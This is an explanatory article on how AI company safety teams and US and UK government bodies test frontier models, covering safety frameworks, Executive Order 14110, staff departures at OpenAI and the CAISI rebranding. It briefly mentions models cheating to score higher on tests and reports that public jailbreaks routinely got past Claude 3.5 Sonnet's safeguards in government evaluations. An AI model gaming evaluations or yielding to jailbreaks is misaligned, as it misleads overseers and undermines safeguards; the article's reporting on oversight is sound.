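# Company AI safety teams and state oversight of AI safety

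## What company safety teams and state bodies each do

AI companies employ staff to test their models for danger, and since 2023 several governments have set up bodies that do part of the same work. In June 2026, White House officials told the US government's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In July, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, placed its safety teams under a vice president who is also responsible for research, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Whether changes like these move safety work from companies to the state depends on whether that work means the tests, the people who run them, the results, or the final decision.

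### Inside a company safety team

A company safety team is the staff at an AI developer who test its models for danger, build safeguards or advise on release. They work mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Their basic tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, testers might measure a model's ability to carry out cyber-attacks by placing it in a simulated computer network, giving it a goal such as reaching a protected server, and recording how often it succeeds over many attempts. They can test a version with the safeguards switched off to find the most the model can do, and then test the version meant for customers to find how much of that a malicious user could get it to do. A low score doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, because better instructions, better software tools or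 more attempts may raise it. The result therefore depends partly on the testers' skill and the time they get.

Safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests, running separate programs that scan requests and answers, and restricting who can use the most dangerous functions. Alignment research is about whether the model itself pursues the goals its developers intend, including when it could score higher on a test by cheating.

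The safety team uses this work to advise on release. The large developers have written safety frameworks, which are policies that tie levels of dangerous capability to safeguards. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The team compares its test results with the levels in the framework and tells the people in charge whether the safeguards are good enough. When the model is released, the developer usually publishes a system card that describes the tests, their results and the safeguards. The developer writes the card and chooses what goes into it.

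The team therefore knows much that outsiders do not. It can study versions of the model that never reach the public and read training records and the results of tests that went badly. It also knows how many days it had before launch. An outside researcher typically gets the finished product and the system card. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), and the experts described companies using this advantage, mostly by withholding information. One interviewee pointed to GPT-4, about which OpenAI disclosed less than it had about earlier models, although other developers at the time still released such data.

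A safety team's knowledge does not give it power, however, because the team reports to executives whose company earns money from a release and may lose ground to a competitor by waiting. When the safety researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. His account gives only one side of a dispute he lost, but it shows that a team member who loses such an argument can resign and say why. The number of people working on safety also matters. In an opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

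Being inside the company still has an advantage, because safety staff who work alongside the model's builders can get a fault corrected during training. An outside tester who receives the model shortly before launch sees it when most of the choices have already been made and are hard to reverse.

### Four kinds of state body

The state bodies with an interest in frontier models have different powers over companies and different aims, though public discussion tends to lump them together as "the government".

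State evaluators test AI models but cannot by themselves order a company to do anything, so they need the goodwill of the companies they test. Two examples are CAISI, which is part of the US Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has more than 100 technical staff and describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI would hand over new models before release so that government scientists could look for security flaws, according to CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The companies agreed to this and could, in principle, stop.

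A law gives a regulator the power to demand information, order changes or impose fines, and the regulator's aim is compliance with that law. It therefore has more power than an evaluator but a narrower remit. A danger that the legislature did not foresee may fall outside that remit, even if test results are alarming.

A security agency exists to protect the state against hostile powers and, often, to gather intelligence on them. It may know from secret sources what attackers can already do, which makes it a better judge of how much a new model would add to that. A capability that is dangerous in criminal hands may also be useful to the agency, which gives it a reason to want the capability preserved and the details kept secret. Analysts quoted by Hindustan Times in June 2026 said that CAISI, as a civilian agency, had been able to share findings with the public and other researchers. They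 thought this was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control.

Industrial policy is the state's effort to build up chosen domestic industries through subsidies, government purchasing, permits or trade rules. A state body with this task wants domestic developers to lead and their products to sell, so it sees an extra month of testing as a drawback.

Real institutions mix these aims. CAISI is a state evaluator inside a department responsible for American commerce, and White House advisers, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, warned in 2026 that overzealous testing by any agency could slow deployment. It therefore matters which kind of public body does the testing and what its superiors expect of it.

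### Five questions about a release

Arrangements for AI safety that otherwise look quite different can be compared by asking who tests the model, who sets the danger threshold, who decides on release, who sees the results, and who is accountable for failure.

Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company's own safety team tests it. The company's safety framework sets the danger threshold, which might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. The company wrote this framework and can rewrite it. Executives decide whether to release the model after hearing the team's advice. Only the executives and the team see all the test results, while everyone else has to rely on the system card. If criminals later use the model to shut down a hospital, the company may lose customers or face a lawsuit, but no outside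 body is responsible for finding out whether it followed its own framework.

The same company answers every question here, with only the courts and the market as outside checks. It may still decide well, with scrupulous staff and a sensible threshold, but an outsider cannot tell a careful decision from a careless one until something has gone wrong.

If a company lends its model to a state evaluator for two weeks before launch, a group outside the company also tests the model and sees the results. The company still sets the safety threshold and decides whether to launch, so an evaluator that finds a serious danger can only warn. A regulator would change more, because it could demand the test records, check the company's conduct against its legal duties and impose a fine. If a security agency took over the testing, it might be better informed than the civilian evaluator when examining the company's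 claims, but the public would probably learn less.

Independence here means that different bodies test the model, set the threshold and decide on release, and it comes in degrees. In May 2024 OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee that could make recommendations to the full board, and its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). By September 2026 a committee under Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had final authority over whether OpenAI released a model, according to Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*. That separates the decision from the executives who run the business but keeps it inside OpenAI.

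State bodies can also lack independence, in their case from politicians rather than companies. By November 2026, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff were reporting informally to a White House office that month, according to unnamed sources in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

Transparency is how much people outside the developer and the testing body can see of the results and the thresholds used to judge them. A result is hard to interpret without its threshold, because a 30% success rate could be reassuring or alarming depending on where the threshold was set. The testing rules can also be secret. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, even after reaching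 an agreement with a non-profit group that had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act.

Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a failure to someone who can impose a consequence. This requires some transparency, but not necessarily to the public, since a regulator or court can hold a company to account using confidential evidence. Transparency is also separate from independence. A company can publish long, candid system cards while testing and approving its own models, and a government may test models independently of the company but in secret.

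### What can move to the state

People who say that safety work has moved to the government may mean any of four things, and each can happen without the others.

People move easily between companies and state bodies. UK AISI's technical team includes senior former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Newcomers to companies and government also come through the same training programmes. GovAI, a research organisation that runs fellowships in AI governance, reported that in 2025 its alumni went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and UK AISI, among other places. Hiring from this pool gives a government expertise immediately, but no new powers.

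A state body can take on a task that the company also continues to do. Under the agreements of May 2026, government scientists would run security tests before release, but the announcement, as reported, did not excuse Google, Microsoft or xAI from running their own. Duplicate testing is useful when the second tester has different methods or motives, but much less so if it repeats the company's tests with less time and a less complete version of the model.

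Authority is the power to set the threshold or stop a release, and only a law, an order or a contract can transfer it. A state evaluator may therefore take over much of the testing without gaining any authority.

When a company gives the state test results or incident reports, the state may publish them or keep them secret. If a company used to publish a result and now gives it to an agency that keeps it secret, the state knows more and everyone else knows less. Whether that counts as better oversight depends on how far one trusts the agency to act on what it reads.

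### Regulatory capture and the revolving door

Companies have an interest in the outcome of safety work, which is one reason to move some of it to the state, but they can gain influence over the state body too. Regulatory capture occurs when a public body shifts towards the interests of those it oversees. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a very wide definition from Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers every process by which special interests affect state intervention. Under that definition, even persuading an agency to correct a technical mistake counts as a small degree of capture. Wei and colleagues use a narrower definition, which requires that a policy go against the public interest and result from industry influence on policymakers. The narrower definition is more useful here because a state evaluator has to talk to developers to do its job.

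It is also harder to apply. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with experts in the United States, and the interviewees named 14 goals that AI regulation should serve. Interviewees in 15 of the interviews agreed on preventing harm, but they differed on the other goals. People with different views of the public interest will also disagree about when a policy goes against it.

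In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory, established firms seek strict rules to keep newcomers out. Most of the experts instead feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed firms using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought the idea hardly applied in an industry where training a single model may cost a billion dollars.

Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up as a means of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Interviewees gave Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of agenda-setting, because lawmakers may use rules that a company publishes early as their starting point. A government could therefore take over the legal authority to set the danger threshold and then copy the number from a company document. Wei and colleagues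 also note that self-regulation can be beneficial and that such a policy may be thoughtful.

Most of the interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. The study was small and based on opinions, and there was little AI regulation to capture at the time. The researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI, which avoids one bias but may introduce another.

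Later work with larger samples has not settled the matter. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 news articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits, and counted 249 cases that fit one of 27 patterns of corporate capture. The most common patterns involved storylines such as "regulation stifles innovation" and disputed readings or breaches of existing law. These cases are good evidence that companies attempt regulatory capture, but weaker evidence about whether any official decided differently as a result, which both of the conditions above require.

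*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the written comments that anyone may send to a US federal agency, to test the idea that industry wins by burying officials in technical material. Across 2,664 comments on 40 proposals and requests for information, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters after adjustment for comment length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. The study found little support for the view that comments alone are a means of regulatory capture, but it did not cover conversations that leave no public record, which worried the experts in the earlier interviews.

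An AI evaluator is vulnerable to pressure from developers because it depends on them for access to models and may lose access to the next one if its report is unwelcome. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would also face pressure from lawyers, media companies, health-care providers and other groups whose income AI threatens, and could end up serving them even without corruption.

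The revolving door is the movement of staff between government and the industry it oversees. The Revolving Door Project, an American campaign group, counted 98 former senior Biden administration officials at companies active in AI, and later put the figure above 100, with 22 at OpenAI. In Britain, Rishi Sunak, who founded UK AISI as prime minister, now advises Anthropic and Microsoft, according to City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll*. These moves do not show that any official treated a future employer leniently, and the campaign group acknowledges that government cuts may have pushed some people out.

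A strict ban would make it harder for the government to find experts, because few people can do this work and most of them learned it in companies. Paul Christiano helped develop a central training technique at OpenAI, left in 2021, and later advised CAISI. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit whose safety committee oversees OpenAI's practices. Cadena 3 reported that he would continue advising the government but recuse himself from model evaluations and from matters concerning OpenAI. The recusal addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, but it also removes one of the government's experts from evaluations that require expertise.

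In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) asked readers not to take his appointment as an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices. He wrote that the world should judge all developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Judging dangerous capabilities this way requires an outside body with access to the model and permission to publish what it finds, and CAISI had lost its permission to publish three months earlier.

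## 2023 and 2024: companies write safety frameworks and governments found institutes

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no American law covered the testing of frontier models, and developers wrote the first rules themselves. The US government first collected promises from developers, then ordered them to report on their tests. It published tests of its own only in the last weeks of 2024.

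### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, sets them out. The most important one for company safety teams was on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. The companies promised that both their own staff and outsiders would do this, looking for misuse, harm to society and threats to national security, such as help with biological weapons or cyber-attacks. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run.

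The commitments were non-binding and applied only to models more powerful than the best then in existence, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The companies agreed in general terms to make products safe before release, but the commitments set no standard that products had to meet, so each company still judged what counted as safe. The testing wasn't much of a change either, since many AI companies already did red-teaming, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023).

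When eight more companies signed up to the voluntary commitments in September 2023, the White House called them "an important bridge to government action" (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's first frameworks

A week later, on 19 September, Anthropic put its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect. Anthropic (2023) credited part of the idea to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a non-profit testing group now called METR, who were working on a version that any developer could adopt. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did much of the drafting. In remarks about Britain's AI Safety Summit, which Anthropic published, he said he had spent 10 to 20% of his time on the policy for three months.

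Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level pairs a degree of danger with the precautions it calls for. ASL-1 was for harmless systems such as a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to give an attacker much practical help. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a list of tasks testing for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophic" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

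ASL-3 required two sets of safeguards. Before training such a model, Anthropic would have to secure the weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them and even a state would find the theft expensive. The company could release the model only if world-class experts had spent at least many dozens of hours per subject trying to get it to help cause a catastrophe and had failed. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay the release.

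A model grows more capable during training, so a developer that tests too rarely may overshoot a threshold without noticing. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvement in methods. It aimed to make the tests trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, so a model that narrowly avoided triggering one test would still be below the dangerous level at the next. This margin works only if the testers know roughly where that level is, and Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet put a true upper limit on what a model can do.

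If a test gave a warning and the next level's security measures were not in place, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious, it could write a new one, amend the policy and resume training. The board had to approve any amendment, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that owns no shares in Anthropic but has a say in choosing its directors. A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, would report to the board and the trust every quarter and list any shortcomings.

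These procedures would have made it awkward for a hurried manager to drop a safeguard quietly. But everyone who applied them worked for Anthropic or sat on one of its governing bodies. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, described the measures as ones the company was adopting unilaterally.

OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, under which staff would rate each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, the model's ability to act on its own, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. In cybersecurity, a model would rate medium if it made attackers about twice as efficient at key tasks. It would rate high if it could develop valuable new attacks on well-defended systems without human help, and critical if it could do the same across all software.

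Each area got two ratings, one without safeguards and one with them. For the first, testers would also use versions of the model specially trained for the misuse in question. OpenAI could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the separate limit on development. A limit on release alone does nothing about a dangerous model that someone steals or the company uses internally.

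OpenAI's Preparedness team, led by Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would run the tests and report every month to a Safety Advisory Group. The group would make a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he named would decide. The company's leaders chose the group's members and could act without the group, and OpenAI stated that the group had no power to "filibuster" a decision.

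OpenAI's board could reverse the chief executive's decisions, which led to headlines such as KION's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*. That power was less reassuring than it would have been a month earlier, before the directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. A later board would presumably think hard before overruling him on a launch.

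OpenAI also promised audits by qualified outsiders, at intervals that its own advisory group would set.

### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, after Anthropic had published its framework and before OpenAI had. In it, he told the Commerce Secretary to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models" (roughly, large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security). The companies had to report their training plans, who owned the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests (Federal Register, 2023).

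Until Commerce settled on a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster with that capacity, running at full speed, would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the general threshold, so officials evidently meant the rule for the next generation of models.

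Counting operations is useful because a company can do it before anyone has tested the model. But the count is a crude guide to danger, because better training methods allow a smaller run to produce the same abilities.

The order also required companies to report test results but did not require them to run tests, so a company that had done little testing had little to report. Companies had to hand over the results of tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department. Until that guidance existed, they had to hand over the results of any tests they had already run on matters such as biological weapons and software flaws. The reporting rules gave officials no way to stop a release because of the results, and companies still set the thresholds and decided what to release.

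Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law that gives presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence. The Commerce Department relied on its authority under the Act to survey industries that matter to the military. The administration therefore did not need a vote in Congress, but the next president could end the duty. Critics objected that Congress had meant the Act for production emergencies, and the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finished it. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

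### Departures and silence at OpenAI

Companies faced few outside requirements, so much depended on whether their safety staff had the resources to do their work and the freedom to complain if they did not. OpenAI became the test case for both in 2024.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems and pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

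Both men left in May 2024, but only Leike publicly blamed OpenAI's approach to safety. Besides his complaint about "shiny products", he wrote that he had long disagreed with the leadership over priorities and that his team had at times struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received its 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. The pledge had always been hard to check, because no outsider could see the accounts and a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, spread over four years, would have been a small and shrinking share of a fast-growing total.

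OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was distributing the work across its research groups. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Spreading safety researchers among the people who build the models has advantages, but it leaves no team leader with a budget to defend or a public promise to cite when someone cuts that budget.

Leike could speak freely about this, but many of his former colleagues believed they could not. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The terms also forbade them to mention the promise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, resigned that spring because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. He refused to sign, though he thought he would lose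 most of his family's wealth.

Altman answered that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he had not known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms. Even if OpenAI never took back any shares, the threat may have kept former employees quiet, so their earlier silence is weak evidence that they had no complaints.

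On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Their main argument was that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers that worried the signatories broke no law, because hardly any law on AI existed. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risk, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish anyone who went public after those routes had failed.

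The last request was the hardest for a company to accept, since an employee may be wrong about the danger or about what is safe to disclose. The signatories allowed for the protection of trade secrets. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was essential. It also said it already had an anonymous hotline, though a company-run hotline is little help to employees whose complaint is about the company's leaders.

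OpenAI's AGI Readiness team lasted until October. It advised OpenAI on whether the company and the rest of the world could cope with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI would move the team's members elsewhere. He gave milder reasons than Leike had, saying he wanted more freedom to publish, more independence, and time for questions that affected the whole industry. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. He thought OpenAI's leaders would agree, and he said that whether the company and the world were on course to be ready in time was a separate question. OpenAI said it supported his decision and looked forward to learning from his work.

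### The US AI Safety Institute

The US Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), a small testing body, in November 2023, as Britain was founding its own institute. The department housed it in NIST, which specialises in measurement and technical standards. The institute began work in February 2024, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024), with Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House economic adviser, as director. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it that year.

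In April 2024 Commerce appointed Paul Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety, to design and run tests of frontier models. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, the parent of ARC Evals, and was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until he took the post. He had also helped come up with the idea of Anthropic's framework, and his new job would include testing Anthropic's models for the government.

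VentureBeat reported in March, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST employees were threatening to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. They feared that his links to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into preventing extreme risks from AI, would damage the institute's objectivity. Other critics noted that he had publicly put the chance of AI ending in disaster as high as about 50%, and worried that attention to speculative dangers would crowd out work on harms AI was already causing.

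It is unclear how many people at NIST shared these fears. Very few people had more experience than Christiano in testing models for dangerous abilities. But his ties to two of the companies whose models he would test seem to be the more serious problem, and stepping down from the trust resolved only part of it.

The institute could see unreleased models only if the companies agreed. On 29 August 2024 it announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes as the first of their kind. The institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. It would also do joint research with the companies on how to measure and reduce risks, and it planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S.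 AI Safety Institute*, pointed out that the agreements were not legally binding.

A month earlier, the institute had issued its first draft guidance for developers on evaluating and reducing risks, according to a NIST bulletin. The guidance came out ten months after Anthropic's framework and seven months after OpenAI's.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The agreements soon led to two joint pre-deployment evaluations with UK AISI. The institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Both models are long out of date, and their scores now mainly show what a government could find out at the time.

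For each model, the two institutes ran separate tests during what they called a limited period of access, and they gave the company their findings before launch. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, cyber-attacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the same subjects except the safeguards. Neither summary gives the length of access in days.

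Many of the tests ran the model as an agent. The testers' software described a task and the available tools, the model proposed a command, and the software ran it in a sealed-off computer and returned the result. This repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. In the American cyber tests of o1, each model had ten attempts at each of 40 public hacking puzzles, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The institutes compared both models with others already on the market.

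| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking puzzles (US AISI) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level cyber tasks (UK AISI) | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| Improving another AI model (US AISI) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

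Most of the gaps are small. Claude trails by one puzzle out of 40. The institutes measured uncertainty by dividing the spread of scores across tasks by the square root of the number of tasks. For 40 puzzles and a score near 40%, this gives a standard error of about eight percentage points. Even o1's lead of ten points, or four puzzles, is therefore only suggestive, although o1 solved three cryptography puzzles that no other model had solved.

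The results also depended on the set-up. In the published results for Claude, no model scored above 36% on the UK apprentice-level tasks. A month later the best comparison model reached 46%, even though the institutes drew their comparison models from the same small group. NIST's summary gives o1's score on these tasks as 36%, but the full technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), gives it as 46%. The lower figure is the same as Claude's from the month before, so it may be a copying error.

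In biology, Claude did worse than human experts on most of US AISI's multiple-choice research questions, but it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when testers gave it specialist software. UK AISI also tested biology but withheld its results for both models. Secrecy about dangerous findings therefore began while civilian institutes were in charge. This was understandable, because a detailed account of how a model helps with pathogens could help someone who wants to cause harm.

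The clearest finding was that jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it should refuse, could get past Claude's built-in safeguards. US AISI succeeded in most cases using jailbreaks that were already public, and UK AISI found that it could do so routinely. Earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other developers' models. Anthropic released Claude anyway, and the agreement did not require it to hold the model back.

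The tests of o1 had more problems. OpenAI had supplied an early version that lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release and often made mistakes when using software tools. The testers adapted their software to help it recover, and warned that a better-adjusted version might score higher. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reviewed records of the cyber tests and advised on how realistic the puzzles were. Security agencies were thus already advising a civilian institute in 2024, and that institute published the results.

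In their report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) told readers not to treat the results as a sign of whether any model was safe or fit for release. They had spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and they expected ordinary users to find better techniques after launch than the testers had.

The public saw none of the results at launch. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint test and a separate assessment by METR, and OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions the institutes' evaluations, but neither includes the institutes' results. The institutes published their findings on Claude four weeks after its release and their findings on o1 thirteen days after o1's.

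## 2025: the US institute turns from safety to security and competitiveness

The US AI Safety Institute survived Trump's return to office, but its future was uncertain. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. That month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Congress had never written the institute's purpose into law, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could change it without new legislation. He did so in a press release on 3 June 2025, which announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

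### What the new name changed

In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He promised that their standards would no longer limit innovators, though the institute had never had the power to limit anyone. He also promised that AI systems would stay secure by "our national security standards". Carvao (2025) found this language somewhat contradictory.

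CAISI stayed inside NIST and kept most of the institute's work. It would still write voluntary guidelines, sign voluntary agreements with developers and test models for dangerous capabilities. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said the new unit's main role looked "more or less the same". *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which MacKenzie wrote for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also treated the change as a new name for the same core mission.

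Even two of the duties that look new on Lutnick's list came from the Biden administration. In a national security memorandum of October 2024, Biden made the institute the government's main contact for AI developers on testing and told it to lead "unclassified" tests of models before release. The contact role spares companies from dealing with a dozen agencies, but it also gives CAISI a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. Because its tests are unclassified, CAISI's staff can measure whether a model solves hacking puzzles but cannot compare its answers with secret weapons designs. Biden had already assigned nuclear risk to the Energy Department, which handles secrets.

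CAISI's scope did narrow somewhat. In 2024 the institute dealt with risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). In his list, Lutnick asks for a focus on "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Biden's memorandum had also named system autonomy, meaning what a model can do without human direction. CAISI could still study autonomy, since the list only gives examples. But someone would have to argue that the risk was demonstrable, which is awkward because testers hope to catch this danger before anyone has demonstrated it.

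The additions mostly concern other countries. Lutnick asked CAISI to compare American and "adversary" AI systems, track the spread of foreign models and look for backdoors, hidden functions that let an outsider misuse a system. CAISI would also represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

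This last task is hard to reconcile with testing. An official who has argued in Brussels that a European testing requirement is unnecessary would find it awkward to report a month later that an American model needs more tests. The task list doesn't show that anyone softened a result for this reason, but it does mean that CAISI's superiors could judge its staff partly by how well American companies did abroad.

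### The AI Action Plan and the argument over NIST

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the text, which consists largely of recommended actions and gives CAISI no new legal powers. CAISI's most important task in the plan is to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyber-attacks and in chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The White House reasoned that adversaries' models would probably soon pose the same dangers as American ones. If so, testing American models also provides intelligence about future Chinese models.

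The plan also has CAISI publish, where appropriate, evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. CAISI would hold meetings on testing at least twice a year and help other federal agencies run their own evaluations. It would work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on understanding and controlling AI systems, and with the intelligence agencies on a standard for the AI they use. The law firm Steptoe noted that CAISI could not issue regulations, but that its findings might prompt bodies with that power to do so.

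The day after the plan came out, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued that NIST should do less of this kind of work. According to FedScoop's *Kratsios*, he told a technology trade association that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into an agency for testing model safety. He thought NIST had strayed from its purpose by running evaluations for existential risk, meaning threats to humanity as a whole. He said NIST exists to set standards and develop the science of measurement. Once it had worked out what a good evaluation looks like, companies could run as many as they wanted, with different ones for different industries.

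The 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 partly support him, because the scores depended on the set-up and there was no agreed standard for the right one. NIST also has a reputation for neutrality, which it could lose by judging particular products.

But it is hard to standardise a measurement without first making many measurements. If companies run all the tests, they are still examining their own products, however good the standard, and a secret or hurried test may not follow the standard at all. Others in Washington wanted to expand the government's role. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended making CAISI the lead federal agency for AI risks, funding it properly and planning for compulsory testing in case voluntary arrangements failed. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on the Action Plan, argued that both parties should want the government to have the staff, expertise and authority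 to guard against these risks.

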